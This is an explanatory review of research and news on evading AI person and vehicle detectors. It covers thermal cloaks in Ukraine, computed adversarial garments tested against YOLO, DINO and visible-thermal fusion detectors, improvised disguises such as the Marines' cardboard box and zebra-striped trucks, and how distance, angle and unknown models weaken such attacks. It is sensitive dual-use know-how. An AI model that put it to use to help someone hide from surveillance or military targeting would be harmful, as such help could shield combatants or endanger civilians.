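Many of the reports are unfavourable. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's anti-drone cloaks are useless* (2025) relays an account in The Telegraph of Russian cloaks that showed up as cold spots against warmer ground. The former British colonel Hamish de Bretton-Gordon told the newspaper that "because of the contrast, it makes them more acquirable than less". A coat that reflects a cold sky would produce this effect, though the article blames flawed technology and poor training.

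Other soldiers had better equipment but wore it badly. Espreso, a Ukrainian outlet drawing on the same Telegraph account, describes an assault team whose members gave themselves away by leaving arms, legs or heads uncovered. Carelessness may not be the only cause. Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops are hiding from Ukraine’s deadly night-vision drones* calls the mistake understandable, because the blanket hides a soldier by trapping heat, which also makes it very uncomfortable, especially in summer, and the obvious relief is to loosen it.

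Partial concealment can also make people overconfident enough to move into the open. Militarnyi's *Deceptive defense* describes footage from Ukraine's 60th Mechanized Brigade of Russian infantry crossing open terrain in thermal ponchos, apparently at dawn, when operators switch from thermal drones to daylight ones. The ponchos offset some of the thermal contrast, but the drones still found and struck the soldiers, and Militarnyi concludes that they had overestimated their equipment. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s cloaks of invisibility fail to fool Ukrainian drones on front lines* (2025) reports the same overconfidence among troops on another part of the front and says it made them easier targets. On these accounts, a cloak sometimes left people worse off than if they had never used it, which a fallback was not supposed to do.

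In Euromaidan Press' *A Russian soldier dressed as a penguin*, however, a soldier in a thermal poncho is barely visible in the attacking drone's thermal image. The drone still killed the soldier, and the article suggests that the poncho may first have been spotted with an ordinary daylight camera. Cooperativa's *Capas antidrones ayudan a hacer "invisibles" a los soldados ucranianos* (2026) reports that cloaks made by Ukrainian volunteers save lives. The volunteers' leader, Natalia Tjorzevska, is a secondary-school teacher, which suggests that people can make such cloaks without a laboratory. Cooperativa also reports that the drones' operators use ordinary cameras together with thermal ones.

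This evidence doesn't establish a success rate for the cloaks. Most videos of failed cloaks come from the units that hit the wearers, and soldiers whom no drone found don't appear in footage. The favourable reports come mostly from people who make or supply the cloaks. iHLS's *Ukrainian Military Introduces Thermal-Camouflage Poncho to Counter Infrared Surveillance* mentions official certification and field trials of one Ukrainian design but gives no detection figures. In *В ВС РФ начали поставлять накидку, защищающую от тепловизоров*, written for the Russian state outlet Vesti, Захарова (2026) reports a manufacturer's statement that it has delivered more than 1,000 thermal capes. Continued supply is weak evidence that cloaks work, because it shows only that somebody thinks they are worth having.

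### Heat patterns that fool a detector

Researchers have run controlled comparisons for the second aim, because they can test a detector in a laboratory and count its misses. In the most informative one, now four years old, Zhu and colleagues made a garment that blocked heat in some places and let it through in others, so that a thermal camera recorded an image like a large QR code. A computer chose the arrangement to defeat the detector YOLOv3, much as it would for a printed pattern.

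Five volunteers wore each of four garments and turned on the spot at three distances from the camera, which gave 900 frames per garment. The computed pattern lowered YOLOv3's average precision by 64.6%. A random arrangement of the same kind of blocks lowered it by 28.3%, a fully insulated garment by 22.8%, and ordinary clothes by 4.0%.

The fully insulated garment was designed to hide the most heat, but surprisingly it did only about a third as well as the computed pattern and slightly worse than a random one. Presumably the detector relies on shape as well as warmth, and an evenly cool torso between a warm head and warm legs still has the outline of a person. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a simple cloak will also work on software, but the result comes from only one garment and one old detector. A cloak that covered the whole body and matched the background might do much better.

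*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, the source of the simulation described earlier, updates the result with an August 2026 garment tested on real people. The garment is a coat that looks ordinary to the eye, with heat-blocking areas on the inside. Volunteers rotated in front of a thermal camera, half of the time indoors and half outdoors, and each wore all three garments in the same positions. The researchers took 6,000 images from 100 videos and ran YOLOv9 on them.

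| Garment | Attack success rate, indoors | Attack success rate, outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothing | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Random heat pattern | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Computed heat pattern | 80.11% | 76.85% |

Random heat patches hid their wearers in about a quarter of the images, whereas random camouflage never hid anybody in the 2023 tests against ordinary cameras. This is perhaps because thermal images contain so little detail that disturbing any of it matters. Random patches therefore offer some protection to a household without a computed pattern, but a machine that detects the wearer in three images out of four will still find them.

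The computed garment's success rates also depend on the test conditions. A detection counted only if the detector gave it a score of at least 0.7, which helps the garment, and a badly placed box counted as a miss. Above about 30 °C the insulated patches come close to body temperature, so the pattern fades. Crossing the arms covers much of the pattern on the chest, and it cut the success rate for standing volunteers from 81.06% to 60.79%. Success also fell quickly once the camera was more than eight metres away. Time and weather had less effect. The rate fell from 83.17% to 77.83% after five hours, and it was 74.58% in fog, compared with 78.08% in sunshine.

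Changing the detector lowered the success rate more than any of these factors except distance. When volunteers wore the garment computed for YOLOv9, it succeeded 50.11% of the time against the closely related YOLOv8 but only 18.55% against DINO, a detector with a different design. The DINO rate is lower than the rate random patches achieved against YOLOv9. A new garment, computed against three detectors at once, raised the rates to 68.33% for YOLOv8 and 57.29% for DINO.

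*Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that found a heat pattern to fool a detector without using the detector's internal numbers. The paper reports success rates above 80% at most distances and angles in physical tests. But the program still needed the detector's score after every attempt, which someone hiding from an unfamiliar machine couldn't read.

### Two cameras at once

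If a printed pattern doesn't register on a thermal camera and a heat pattern doesn't register on an ordinary one, the obvious countermeasure is to install both cameras. Engineers already had good reasons to combine them, since a thermal camera finds people in the dark and an ordinary camera supplies detail that a thermal image lacks. The combination also looked hard to attack. Suppose a printed shirt hides its wearer from the ordinary camera's detector in 80% of images, and the thermal detector misses the wearer in 5% (both numbers are invented). If the misses are independent and the machine reacts to either detector, the wearer stays hidden in only 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of images.

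How the machine combines, or fuses, data from the two cameras affects what a pattern has to do. With early fusion, the software merges the two images before the detector analyses them. With mid-fusion, it extracts features such as edges and shapes from each image and then merges those. With late fusion, it produces a set of candidate boxes from each camera and merges the boxes and their scores. The fourth option is to run an independent detector for each camera and leave the rest of the machine to handle any disagreement.

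Earlier attempts to fool both visible-light and thermal cameras mostly used flat patches, which worked only when the wearer was roughly facing the camera. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead covered a shirt and trousers with two patterns, one for each camera. Their program divided the surface between the patterns and computed both together. In simulation, the clothes had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 99.6% across all four kinds of fusion.

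For the physical tests, an ordinary camera and a thermal camera simultaneously filmed five volunteers in groups of two to four. They were filmed indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at every angle and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. The 116 videos yielded 5,220 pairs of images. Volunteers wore the computed clothes, ordinary clothes or clothes with a random two-camera pattern, or held an earlier patch designed for both cameras. The detectors were three versions of one fusion detector, and YOLOv11 run separately on each camera's images. The results below are ASRs, in per cent.

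| Garment | Early fusion | Mid-fusion | Late fusion | YOLOv11, ordinary camera | YOLOv11, thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 15.2 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Random pattern | 15.6 | 21.5 | 15.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Earlier patch | 33.4 | 33.3 | 27.6 | 21.0 | 22.2 |
| Computed clothes | 73.5 | 76.5 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 64.4 |

The computed clothes averaged 71.0%, so adding a second camera does not guarantee detection of someone who has planned for both. The random pattern averaged 14.2%, the same as ordinary clothes, so any effect random patches had against a thermal camera alone was absent here.

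The drop from 99.6% to 71.0% understates the gap between simulation and film. The detectors missed people in ordinary clothes in about 0.3% of images in simulation and 14.2% on film, so the real scenes were evidently harder for them whatever people wore. Subtracting those misses leaves about 57 percentage points on film as the clothes' contribution. Some of that may come from misplaced boxes rather than missed people, because Zhu and colleagues counted a detection only if its box had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the true box. The same rule had inflated the results for the printed texture of 2022.

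The average is also misleading because the two YOLOv11 columns give the miss rate for each camera by itself. A machine that reacts when either detector finds someone would miss the wearer only when both fail at once. That can happen in at most 61.2% of cases, and would happen in about 39% if the failures were independent. Two separate detectors with this cautious rule may therefore detect the wearer more reliably than any of the three merged designs, though they would also raise more false alarms. The physical results don't include the combined miss rate, which is the figure someone in hiding would most want to know.

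All of these clothes were tested against detectors that their makers had used to compute the patterns. When Zhu and colleagues swapped detectors in simulation, success depended heavily on which detector the pattern was computed for and which one it faced. The pattern computed for early fusion worked on 99.0% of images with mid-fusion, but on only 11.2% with late fusion and 1.0% with the independent YOLOv11 detectors. A wearer who guessed wrong about the type of detector could therefore lose almost all protection. Computing one pattern against all four kinds together largely removed the problem, again in simulation. Its ASR was between 76.4% and 99.0% on four other detectors not used in the computation. However, those detectors were of the same four kinds as the ones used to compute the pattern.

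## Disguises the machine was never trained on

The garments that worked best against ordinary and thermal cameras were all designed by computation against a known detector. An out-of-distribution disguise relies instead on a guess about the detector's training images. It is appealing as a fallback because anybody can attempt one with things from a garden shed, but most of its famous successes are anecdotes, and the few measurements are less encouraging.

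### Why an unfamiliar appearance can cause a miss

Engineers train a detector to do well on average over the images they have collected. In simplified form, training looks for the settings $\theta$ that minimise

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{g}\pi_g\,R_g(\theta)$$

Here $g$ runs over the kinds of people in the training images, such as walking or kneeling people, $\pi_g$ is each group's share of the total, and $R_g$ is how often the detector misses that group. Suppose 98% of the people are upright and 2% are kneeling (the numbers are invented). A detector that misses 5% of the upright people and 50% of the kneeling ones has an overall miss rate of 5.9%. A second detector that misses 6% of the upright people and 10% of the kneeling ones has an overall miss rate of 6.1%. Training favours the first detector because its overall miss rate is lower, even though it misses kneeling people five times as often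 as the second.

An appearance that never occurs in the training images has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. Training therefore does not directly make the detector respond correctly to it. Researchers call the mismatch between the training images and the images a model receives later *distribution shift*.

Detectors can often find people in disguises they were never trained on. A model that has learned to use heads, shoulders and legs will usually detect someone in a coat unlike any in its training images. But a standard detector has no output that means "unfamiliar". It computes a score for whatever the camera records, and a strange enough input may score high or low.

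A computer can calculate whether an adversarial pattern is likely to fool the machine, but no such calculation exists for a disguise like a cardboard box, so someone has to put it on and test it. The advantage of the box is that it requires no access to the model and doesn't depend on the quirks of its particular learned weights.

The random control garments in the clothing studies suggest that an unfamiliar pattern is not enough to hide a person. A print of random colours is probably about as rare in training photographs as a computed pattern, yet it seldom hid anyone from an ordinary camera in the filmed tests. The wearers still had a head, arms and legs in the usual arrangement. A disguise probably has to cover or change the cues that the detector relies on.

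### The Marines and the cardboard box

*Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the best-known success. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing software to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers in a city, as part of a programme called Squad X. Phil Root, a deputy director at DARPA, told Scharre this is difficult because a person, unlike a tank, looks different when walking, standing or holding a weapon. So a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the machine to provide training data.

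On the seventh day, the exercise became a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected. Eight Marines took part, and the robot detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and another two hid under a cardboard box. "You could hear them giggling the whole time", Root recalled. One stripped a fir tree and carried it in front as cover.

Of these tricks, somersaulting is the clearest case of distribution shift, because the whole body was in view and only its posture and movement were unusual. The box and the tree hid much of the body, so even a well-trained person detector would have had little to work with. A human sentry would have seen no more of the body, but would have known that fir trees don't move across open ground. Software that only locates people in an image can't apply that knowledge. A machine that also tracked unexplained moving objects might have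 detected the tree without recognising the Marine behind it.

The episode is an anecdote about one early system. The published account doesn't mention a repeat of the test. It also mentions no control, such as eight Marines walking up normally on the same day, so it doesn't show how often the machine missed people who weren't trying to hide. Few people can somersault for 300 metres, and the Marines presumably knew that the machine had been trained on people walking, which someone facing an unfamiliar machine wouldn't know.

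Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and almost four more years have passed since. Scharre also argued that such gaps will always exist and that opponents in a war will keep looking for them. That may well be right, but someone who has to hide needs to know which gap a particular machine has.

### Zebra stripes on Russian trucks

The striped trucks in Ukraine are a more recent and more serious case. According to United24 Media, the outlet Defense Express reported a truck with contrasting geometric stripes on 30 May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes photographs of Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in at least two designs. One has roughly straight zebra stripes and the other has leaf-like swirls, and both cover most of the vehicle, down to the tyres.

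The name "dazzle" comes from the First World War. In 1917 the artist Norman Wilkinson devised high-contrast patterns for British ships. The patterns made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course, speed and distance through a periscope, but were not meant to hide it. The patterns on the trucks are apparently meant to confuse software.

Outside observers have inferred this purpose from the timing, because Ukraine was expanding its drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Some of these attacks used the Hornet, a polystyrene drone from the United States that costs a reported $6,000. The broadcaster RFE/RL describes how a Hornet attack reportedly works: AI may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone flies the attack without further steering. One person can therefore supervise several drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military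 trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* adds that operators can confirm or adjust the targets the onboard software picks.

If the paint works, it probably does so at the flagging stage. Newdick suggests it is meant to keep a truck from being noticed during the automated search, before any attack begins. An operator who happens to look at the right part of the video would spot a zebra-striped truck more easily than a green one.

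Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told RFE/RL that the software has probably learned to recognise Russian trucks by their usual forest green and by the letter Z, a symbol of the invasion that many of them carry. If the stripes aren't in the drone's database, he said, they would certainly affect the detector's performance. Todd Humphreys, who gave the "out of distribution" explanation quoted earlier, thinks the paint may be more effective than many people realise. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory in Texas, connects the paint's effect to brittleness, the tendency of vision models to depend on a few very specific features.

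Each paint scheme will be as short-lived as Humphreys predicts only if the drones' developers retrain them. That would take thousands of images of striped trucks, and the Russians could then change the stripes. The swirling design may be a sign that they already have. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but would not discuss specifics. The spokesperson said that a human always authorises the strikes, although some experts have suggested that the Hornet can find and hit targets by itself.

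Getting thousands of images may be easier than it sounds, since Newdick points out that developers can train such software quickly in a digital environment. They could presumably render striped trucks instead of waiting to photograph them. But it is unclear how well this would prepare a drone for patterns nobody has painted yet.

A more basic objection is that thermal cameras mostly do not pick up paint or printed patterns. Strong sun might warm the dark stripes more and leave a faint pattern, but a running engine would still be hot. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, carries part of a France 24 report in which RUSI analyst Reynolds named the conditions that matter. They include the quality of the sensors and algorithms, how a drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and whether the paint is combined with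 thermal camouflage or itself lowers the truck's heat signature. Nobody has published these details for the Hornet or for the paint.

Retraining could also cause false alarms on civilian objects. Software trained on military buses, to use De Cubber's example, should not start flagging school buses. If engineers teach a drone to ignore paint and go by shape, it becomes more likely to mistake a civilian lorry for a military one of the same build, and civilian and military vehicles share the roads in occupied Ukraine.

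Newdick raises the opposite possibility, that engineers could train drones to hunt for the stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks, so a drone could treat any match as hostile by default. This is probably the simplest answer to the paint as long as only the Russian army uses it. The stripes would then mark a vehicle as a target, and a civilian driver who copied them for protection would be in far more danger than one who did not.

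There is no known measurement of the paint's effect. A useful study would compare how often drones flagged striped and plain trucks on the same roads, but only the Ukrainian side could do this. Truck losses would be a poor substitute because human operators choose the targets. The Radionavigation Laboratory noted in July 2026 that remote operators still flew the battlefield drones.

### Tyres on bombers

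Russia had already tried a cruder disguise on aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite images showed bombers parked with old car tyres on their wings. Newdick's publication, *TWZ*, guessed that the tyres were there to confuse missiles and drones that compare the camera's view with stored pictures of the target. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported that explanation, saying that once there are tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

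A weapon that matches stored pictures works differently from a trained detector, but the tyres could defeat both in a similar way, by making the aircraft look unlike the reference images or the training images. Moore's remark suggests that somebody had tried this on real models, though Moore gave no failure rate. According to Newdick, Moore also worried that programmers could spend enormous amounts of time on each new disguise and gain very little once another pattern appeared.

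Parked bombers are easier to disguise than people. They stand still and look much alike from above, and a missile has only a short time to identify them. A pile of tyres might also stop a detector from recognising a person, but the person couldn't move far under it.

### How much today's detectors still miss

Researchers have measured parts of this gap in current software, mostly for makers of driverless cars and construction robots who want to close it. The examples of the Marines and the trucks don't show how large it is.

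Changing posture can make a person somewhat harder to detect. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) tested a detector for robots that work among construction crews in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*. They rendered 200 building-site scenes twice, with the same simulated people in the same places. The people stood upright in one version and held poses taken from images of real workers, such as kneeling or bending, in the other. The detector, YOLO11s, had a detection rate of 54.6% for the standing figures and about 17 percentage points lower for the posed ones.

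A crouching person also takes up less of the picture, which could explain the gap. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues matched the heights of 130 uncrowded figures, for whom the gap had been about 29 points. It was still 18 points when they shrank the standing figures and 25 when they enlarged the posed ones, so size explains only part of it. OWLv2, a text-prompted detector, lost 14.7 points across all the figures, but among the 130 its result was compatible with no difference.

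The detector still found more than a third of the posed figures from single images, so the poses fell well short of making people invisible. The detector also missed nearly half of the people who were simply standing, which suggests that it struggled with the rendered scenes in general. Swapping one set of simulated humans for another changed its success by about as much as the poses did.

The same study suggests why such gaps persist. Engineers often label training images with software and use a filter to discard uncertain cases. In the collection that Agarwal and colleagues examined, kneeling, squatting and deeply bent people made up only about 2% of the examples that remained. Four indirect checks put their rate of passing the filter at 26% to 66% of everyone else's. Nobody has yet confirmed this by checking the rejected images by hand. If it is right, collecting more footage may not help,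 because the filter will keep discarding the examples most useful for training the detector.

The problem was already known in 2017, when *Expecting the Unexpected* tried to train detectors for unusual pedestrians with synthetic images. *PoseExaminer* (Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2023) found that the standard tests for software that estimates body posture mostly resembled its training data, and so concealed its failures. Searching a simulator for failures turned up large regions of realistic poses that the software got wrong.

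Less evidence comes from real footage. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) includes a staged search-and-rescue scene in which a standard neural-network detector failed because the person's outline no longer looked human. In another scene, with fast movement and extreme postures, detection became unstable. The study's own device kept finding the person because it detects how clothing reflects different wavelengths of light, which doesn't depend on posture.

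Even small changes of stance affect how often detectors miss people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on photographs of about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of people on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people in mid-stride, and 6.3 points higher for people in side view than for people with their backs turned.

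Unfamiliarity doesn't explain all of these differences. Straight arms were about three times as common as bent ones in the photographs, yet the detectors missed people with straight arms more often. Covering part of the body had a larger effect than any stance. When a hip, knee or ankle was out of sight, the miss rate rose by 21.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for an eye, ear or the nose. A low wall therefore seems more useful than a mask, although the comparison isn't quite fair, because an eye also counted as hidden when the person had just turned away.

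Further training narrowed some of these gaps and widened others. After Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a small YOLOv12 detector on additional photographs of pedestrians, the gap between the two leg positions fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points at a threshold of 0.75, but the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5.

Some people are harder to detect even without a disguise. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports a 20.14% higher miss rate for children than for adults across eight pedestrian detectors. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. This puts children at greater risk from driverless cars, though it might slightly improve their chances against a hostile machine.

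Evidence on people in wheelchairs is limited. *PMMA* (2026), which introduces more than 28,000 labelled images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, says that few datasets distinguish them from other pedestrians. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) states that detectors guided by text prompts often label wheelchairs as "pedestrians" or "cyclists". This error matters for a car that needs to predict how someone will move, but the machine has still detected the person. In one example, a vision-language model that reasons about the whole scene correctly identified a wheelchair user in an active traffic lane.

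Training on images of people with mobility aids seems to remove much of any gap in detection. Sharma, Hade and Tian, in *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, collected 2,000 images that included many people with wheelchairs, crutches and other aids, and trained five detectors on about 1,400 of them. All five then scored higher on this group than on any other, with an average precision of 0.61 to 0.68, compared with 0.37 to 0.48 for ordinary adults. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a wheelchair has a regular shape that is easy to learn. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the detectors also had to tell older adults from younger ones and often confused them. The results don't apply to detectors without this training, and nobody appears to have published a test of how often current detectors completely miss wheelchair users or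 people in costumes.

The clearest measurement of an unusual appearance defeating a machine comes from reflective clothing, which is meant to make people easier to see. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, reports night-time track tests of three 2023 cars with automatic emergency braking. A dummy crossed the track in plain black clothes or in black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, much like those on road workers' outfits. When the dummy wore plain black under the brightest crosswalk lighting, a Honda CR-V cut its speed by an average of 39% and a Mazda CX-5 by 84%. Neither car slowed at all when the dummy wore the strips, under any lighting. A Subaru Forester stopped for the dummy in every run but one, in which it slowed by more than 80%.

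This test had the control garment and repeated trials that the Squad X story lacks, and it used cars that people can buy. It measured braking, so it can't show whether the software failed to find the dummy or found it but misjudged it. IIHS doesn't know why the Honda and the Mazda failed, though its researcher David Kidd thinks the moving strips probably confounded their sensors. Nobody had designed the strips to fool a car, and a pedestrian couldn't have known from looking at them that only the Subaru would stop.

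## What distance, movement, unknown models and other sensors do to the effect

The same reflective strips stopped two cars from braking but barely affected a third. Computed patterns also work better in some circumstances than in others. Most of their best results come from tests in which the designers had a copy of the detector and the wearer was filmed briefly from a few metres away. A machine in the street may be farther away, run different software, watch for several minutes and have other sensors as well as a camera.

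### Why patterns fade with distance

An object takes up less of a camera's image the farther away it is:

$$n=\frac{Fw}{d}$$

Here $n$ is the object's width in pixels, $w$ is its real width, $d$ is its distance and $F$ is the camera's focal length, measured in pixels. For example, suppose a hypothetical camera with $F=1{,}000$ views a shirt with dark and light stripes 2 cm wide. At 5 metres, each stripe covers four pixels and shows up clearly. The stripes can be told apart out to about 20 metres, where one dark and one light stripe together cover two pixels, the minimum needed. At 50 metres, each stripe covers only 0.4 of a pixel, so every pixel averages dark and light cloth and the shirt looks grey. But a wearer 1.7 metres tall still covers 34 pixels from head to foot at that distance, which may be enough for a detector.

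As distance increases, a camera loses the detail of the pattern while it can still detect the person. A coarser pattern remains visible from farther away, but less of it fits on a shirt.

Zheng and colleagues measured the loss of effect by photographing 30 printed patches with a phone camera. They took 540 frames from three, six and nine metres, at five light levels and from angles of up to 90 degrees on either side. The detector's average precision (AP) rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres, so the patches had lost much of their effect by that distance. An average of 18 frames per patch is too few to tell whether some patches stayed effective at longer range than others.

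In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested adversarial patches from the air. They computed the patches with full knowledge of three detectors, and in digital tests the patches cut detection to nearly zero on all three. Then they attached printed patches to a Jeep, laid others along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The effect stopped above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the patterns. Even at 100 feet, in the examples shown, two of the detectors still picked up the Jeep, though they marked it as two separate objects.

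Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft watch the ground. They conclude that cheaper and more ordinary ways of hiding often work better. They reproduced many published attacks but failed to reproduce some others, and suspected that some of the original results were cherry-picked.

A study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, seems to contradict all this. It used thermal video of military and civilian vehicles between 1,000 and 4,500 metres away. A pattern computed for vehicles at 1,500 metres lowered the detector's accuracy by an average of 89% at the other distances. A shuffled version of the same pattern lowered it by only 16%, so the arrangement mattered.

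But the pattern was a faint overlay that software added across the whole video frame, not paint on the vehicles, so it stayed equally sharp at every distance. Distance normally shrinks the target and blurs a printed pattern at the same time. Here it only shrank the target, and the attack still worked, which suggests that blur is what defeats printed patterns at long range. The result for 4,500 metres means little, since the detector barely worked at that distance even without the overlay. To copy the attack, someone in hiding would have to break into the machine's video feed, and anyone able to do that would have better options than camouflage.

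### Angle, light and a full-size car

When a flat patch turns away from the camera, its width in the image shrinks with the cosine of the angle. It keeps 87% of its width at 30 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees. The 2019 T-shirt had already lost much of its effect at 30 degrees, so folds and hidden parts of the pattern probably matter more than the narrowing. In the phone tests, the patches worked best within 30 degrees of head-on, where AP was 30–50% lower than at other angles even with defensive software running.

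Covering the whole surface should make camouflage work from every angle. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this on a Peugeot 307 wrapped in a printed pattern. They took 394 photographs of the car before and after wrapping, from near and far, from all sides and from a rooftop about two storeys up. They used a confidence threshold of 0.25, which makes it harder for the camouflage to succeed than in most tests. The table gives the percentage of images in which each detector missed the car.

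| Detector | Simulation, plain | Simulation, camouflaged | Real car, plain | Real car, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8 | 59.5 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2 | 63.2 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| RT-DETR | 13.1 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

The simulation exaggerated the effect and ranked the detectors in the wrong order. RT-DETR was the most vulnerable of the three in simulation, with a rise of 50 percentage points, but the least vulnerable on the real car. In *REAP*, Hingun (2023) tested patches on more than 14,000 images of traffic signs and similarly found that success in simple digital simulations doesn't predict how well a patch works in practice.

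Two other detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, missed the camouflaged car slightly less often than the plain one. The pattern probably didn't make the car easier to detect. About a week passed between the two sets of photographs, so the light and camera positions differed, and a gap of a few points in this test could easily be chance.

Part of the loss came from reusing a pattern that the original program had computed for a different model of car, against YOLOv3, and at a size suited to toy cars. Di and colleagues had to stretch, cut and enlarge it to fit the Peugeot. A pattern made for this car would presumably have done better, but it would still have left the windows, wheels and headlights bare, and detectors used those as cues. Patterned clothes have the same problem, since they leave the face and hands bare.

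The camouflage may have worked better from above, where the patterned roof filled the view and hid the wheels. In 26 drone photographs, detectors gave the car labels such as "snowboard", "cell phone" and "bottle", but there are no miss rates for these photographs. Camouflage is less promising for a person seen from directly above, because mostly the head and shoulders are visible and very little of the shirt.

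The evidence conflicts on how light affects the camouflage. YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged car in 17.0% of images by day and 7.6% at dusk, when Di and colleagues think the camera failed to record the fine texture. In the phone tests, the patches became less effective in brighter light. Both results could be right if glare washes out a print in bright light and noise obscures it in dim light, but neither study tested that explanation.

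Dim light also blurs the pattern on anyone who is moving, because a camera needs a longer exposure in the dark. During an exposure of $t$ seconds, a person crossing the view at speed $v$ smears across $Fvt/d$ pixels. With the invented camera from before, someone running at 3 metres per second, 10 metres away, smears across six pixels in a fiftieth of a second. The 2 cm stripes are only two pixels wide at that distance, so any at right angles to the direction of movement vanish, but the runner is 170 pixels tall and remains visible.

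### When the model is unknown

Patterns can transfer because different models often respond to the same cues. A little calculus shows what this depends on. Suppose models A and B give an image $x$ the scores $s_A(x)$ and $s_B(x)$ for "person", and someone computes a small change $\delta$ to lower A's score as fast as possible. The effect on B is roughly

$$s_B(x+\delta)-s_B(x)\ \approx\ \nabla s_B\cdot\delta\ =\ -\,\|\delta\|\,\|\nabla s_B\|\cos\theta$$

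Each gradient $\nabla s$ is the direction of change that raises that model's score fastest, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A change computed for B itself would have $\cos\theta=1$. A change of the same size computed for the other model has half as much effect on B if the gradients are 60 degrees apart, and none if they are 90 degrees apart. Beyond 90 degrees, it makes the person easier to detect. The formula is only a rough guide for clothing, because a patterned shirt is a large change.

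In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an attack kept most of its effect even when the attacker knew almost nothing about the model. The target was a simple classifier of small photographs that was right 73% of the time. An attacker with a full copy of the model lowered its accuracy by 65 percentage points. One who had the training pictures and knew the network's design, but not its learned numbers, lowered it by 63 points. The drop was 57 points with only the pictures, 58 with only the design, and 55 with neither.

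This test was about as favourable to transfer as possible, because the attackers could alter every pixel digitally and the pictures were so uniform that any two models trained on them were likely to resemble each other. Attacks using clothing have transferred less well. The heat-blocking coat designed to fool YOLOv9 succeeded only 18.55% of the time against DINO. The Peugeot's pattern also had little effect on models outside the YOLO family.

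DINO and RT-DETR are both transformers, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to one another. Zheng and colleagues computed digital patches directly against Deformable DETR, another transformer, and cut its AP to 4.56%, the lowest of the eleven detectors they tested. RT-DETR's good result may therefore owe more to the mismatch between patch and model than to its design, although Di and colleagues suggest that it relies more on an object's overall form than on its texture. Directly computed patterns can also affect vision-language models, though in tests by Liang and colleagues they mostly made the models misplace the box.

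Designers who don't know the target can compute a pattern against several models at once. The simplest way is to minimise the average of the models' scores, but an average can hide one model that still finds the wearer, just as it can hide a bad frame in a video. Minimising the worst score avoids this:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{k}\ s_k(x+\delta)$$

Here $s_k$ is the score from the $k$-th model. The resulting pattern is usually weaker against each model than a pattern made for that model alone. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the pattern will work against a model left out of the calculation, although a pattern that works against several different designs probably exploits a weakness they share.

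The fashion label Cap_able sells patterned garments that it tested on YOLO. According to Biometric Update, the face-recognition company NtechLab ran its own software on the label's demonstration videos and reported that it had detected every face. NtechLab had an obvious interest in the result, and finding faces is a different task from finding whole people, but a machine that looks for faces would still have found the wearers.

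### What noRecognition has shown so far

The noRecognition project, run by the American security specialist Bill Swearingen, is looking for patterns that work on many models. According to TechSpot, its program makes a pattern, tries it on detection software, adjusts it and tries again. Swearingen says the program has run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source models he tried, including software used in systems associated with police cameras.

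The 31 million tests show how long the program has been searching, not how often a garment has hidden anyone. Each of the 11 models has failed against at least one pattern, but not necessarily the same one. Someone facing an unknown machine needs a pattern that works against many models. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that beats one model often won't beat several, and that the search now is for "one pattern that works across many models at once".

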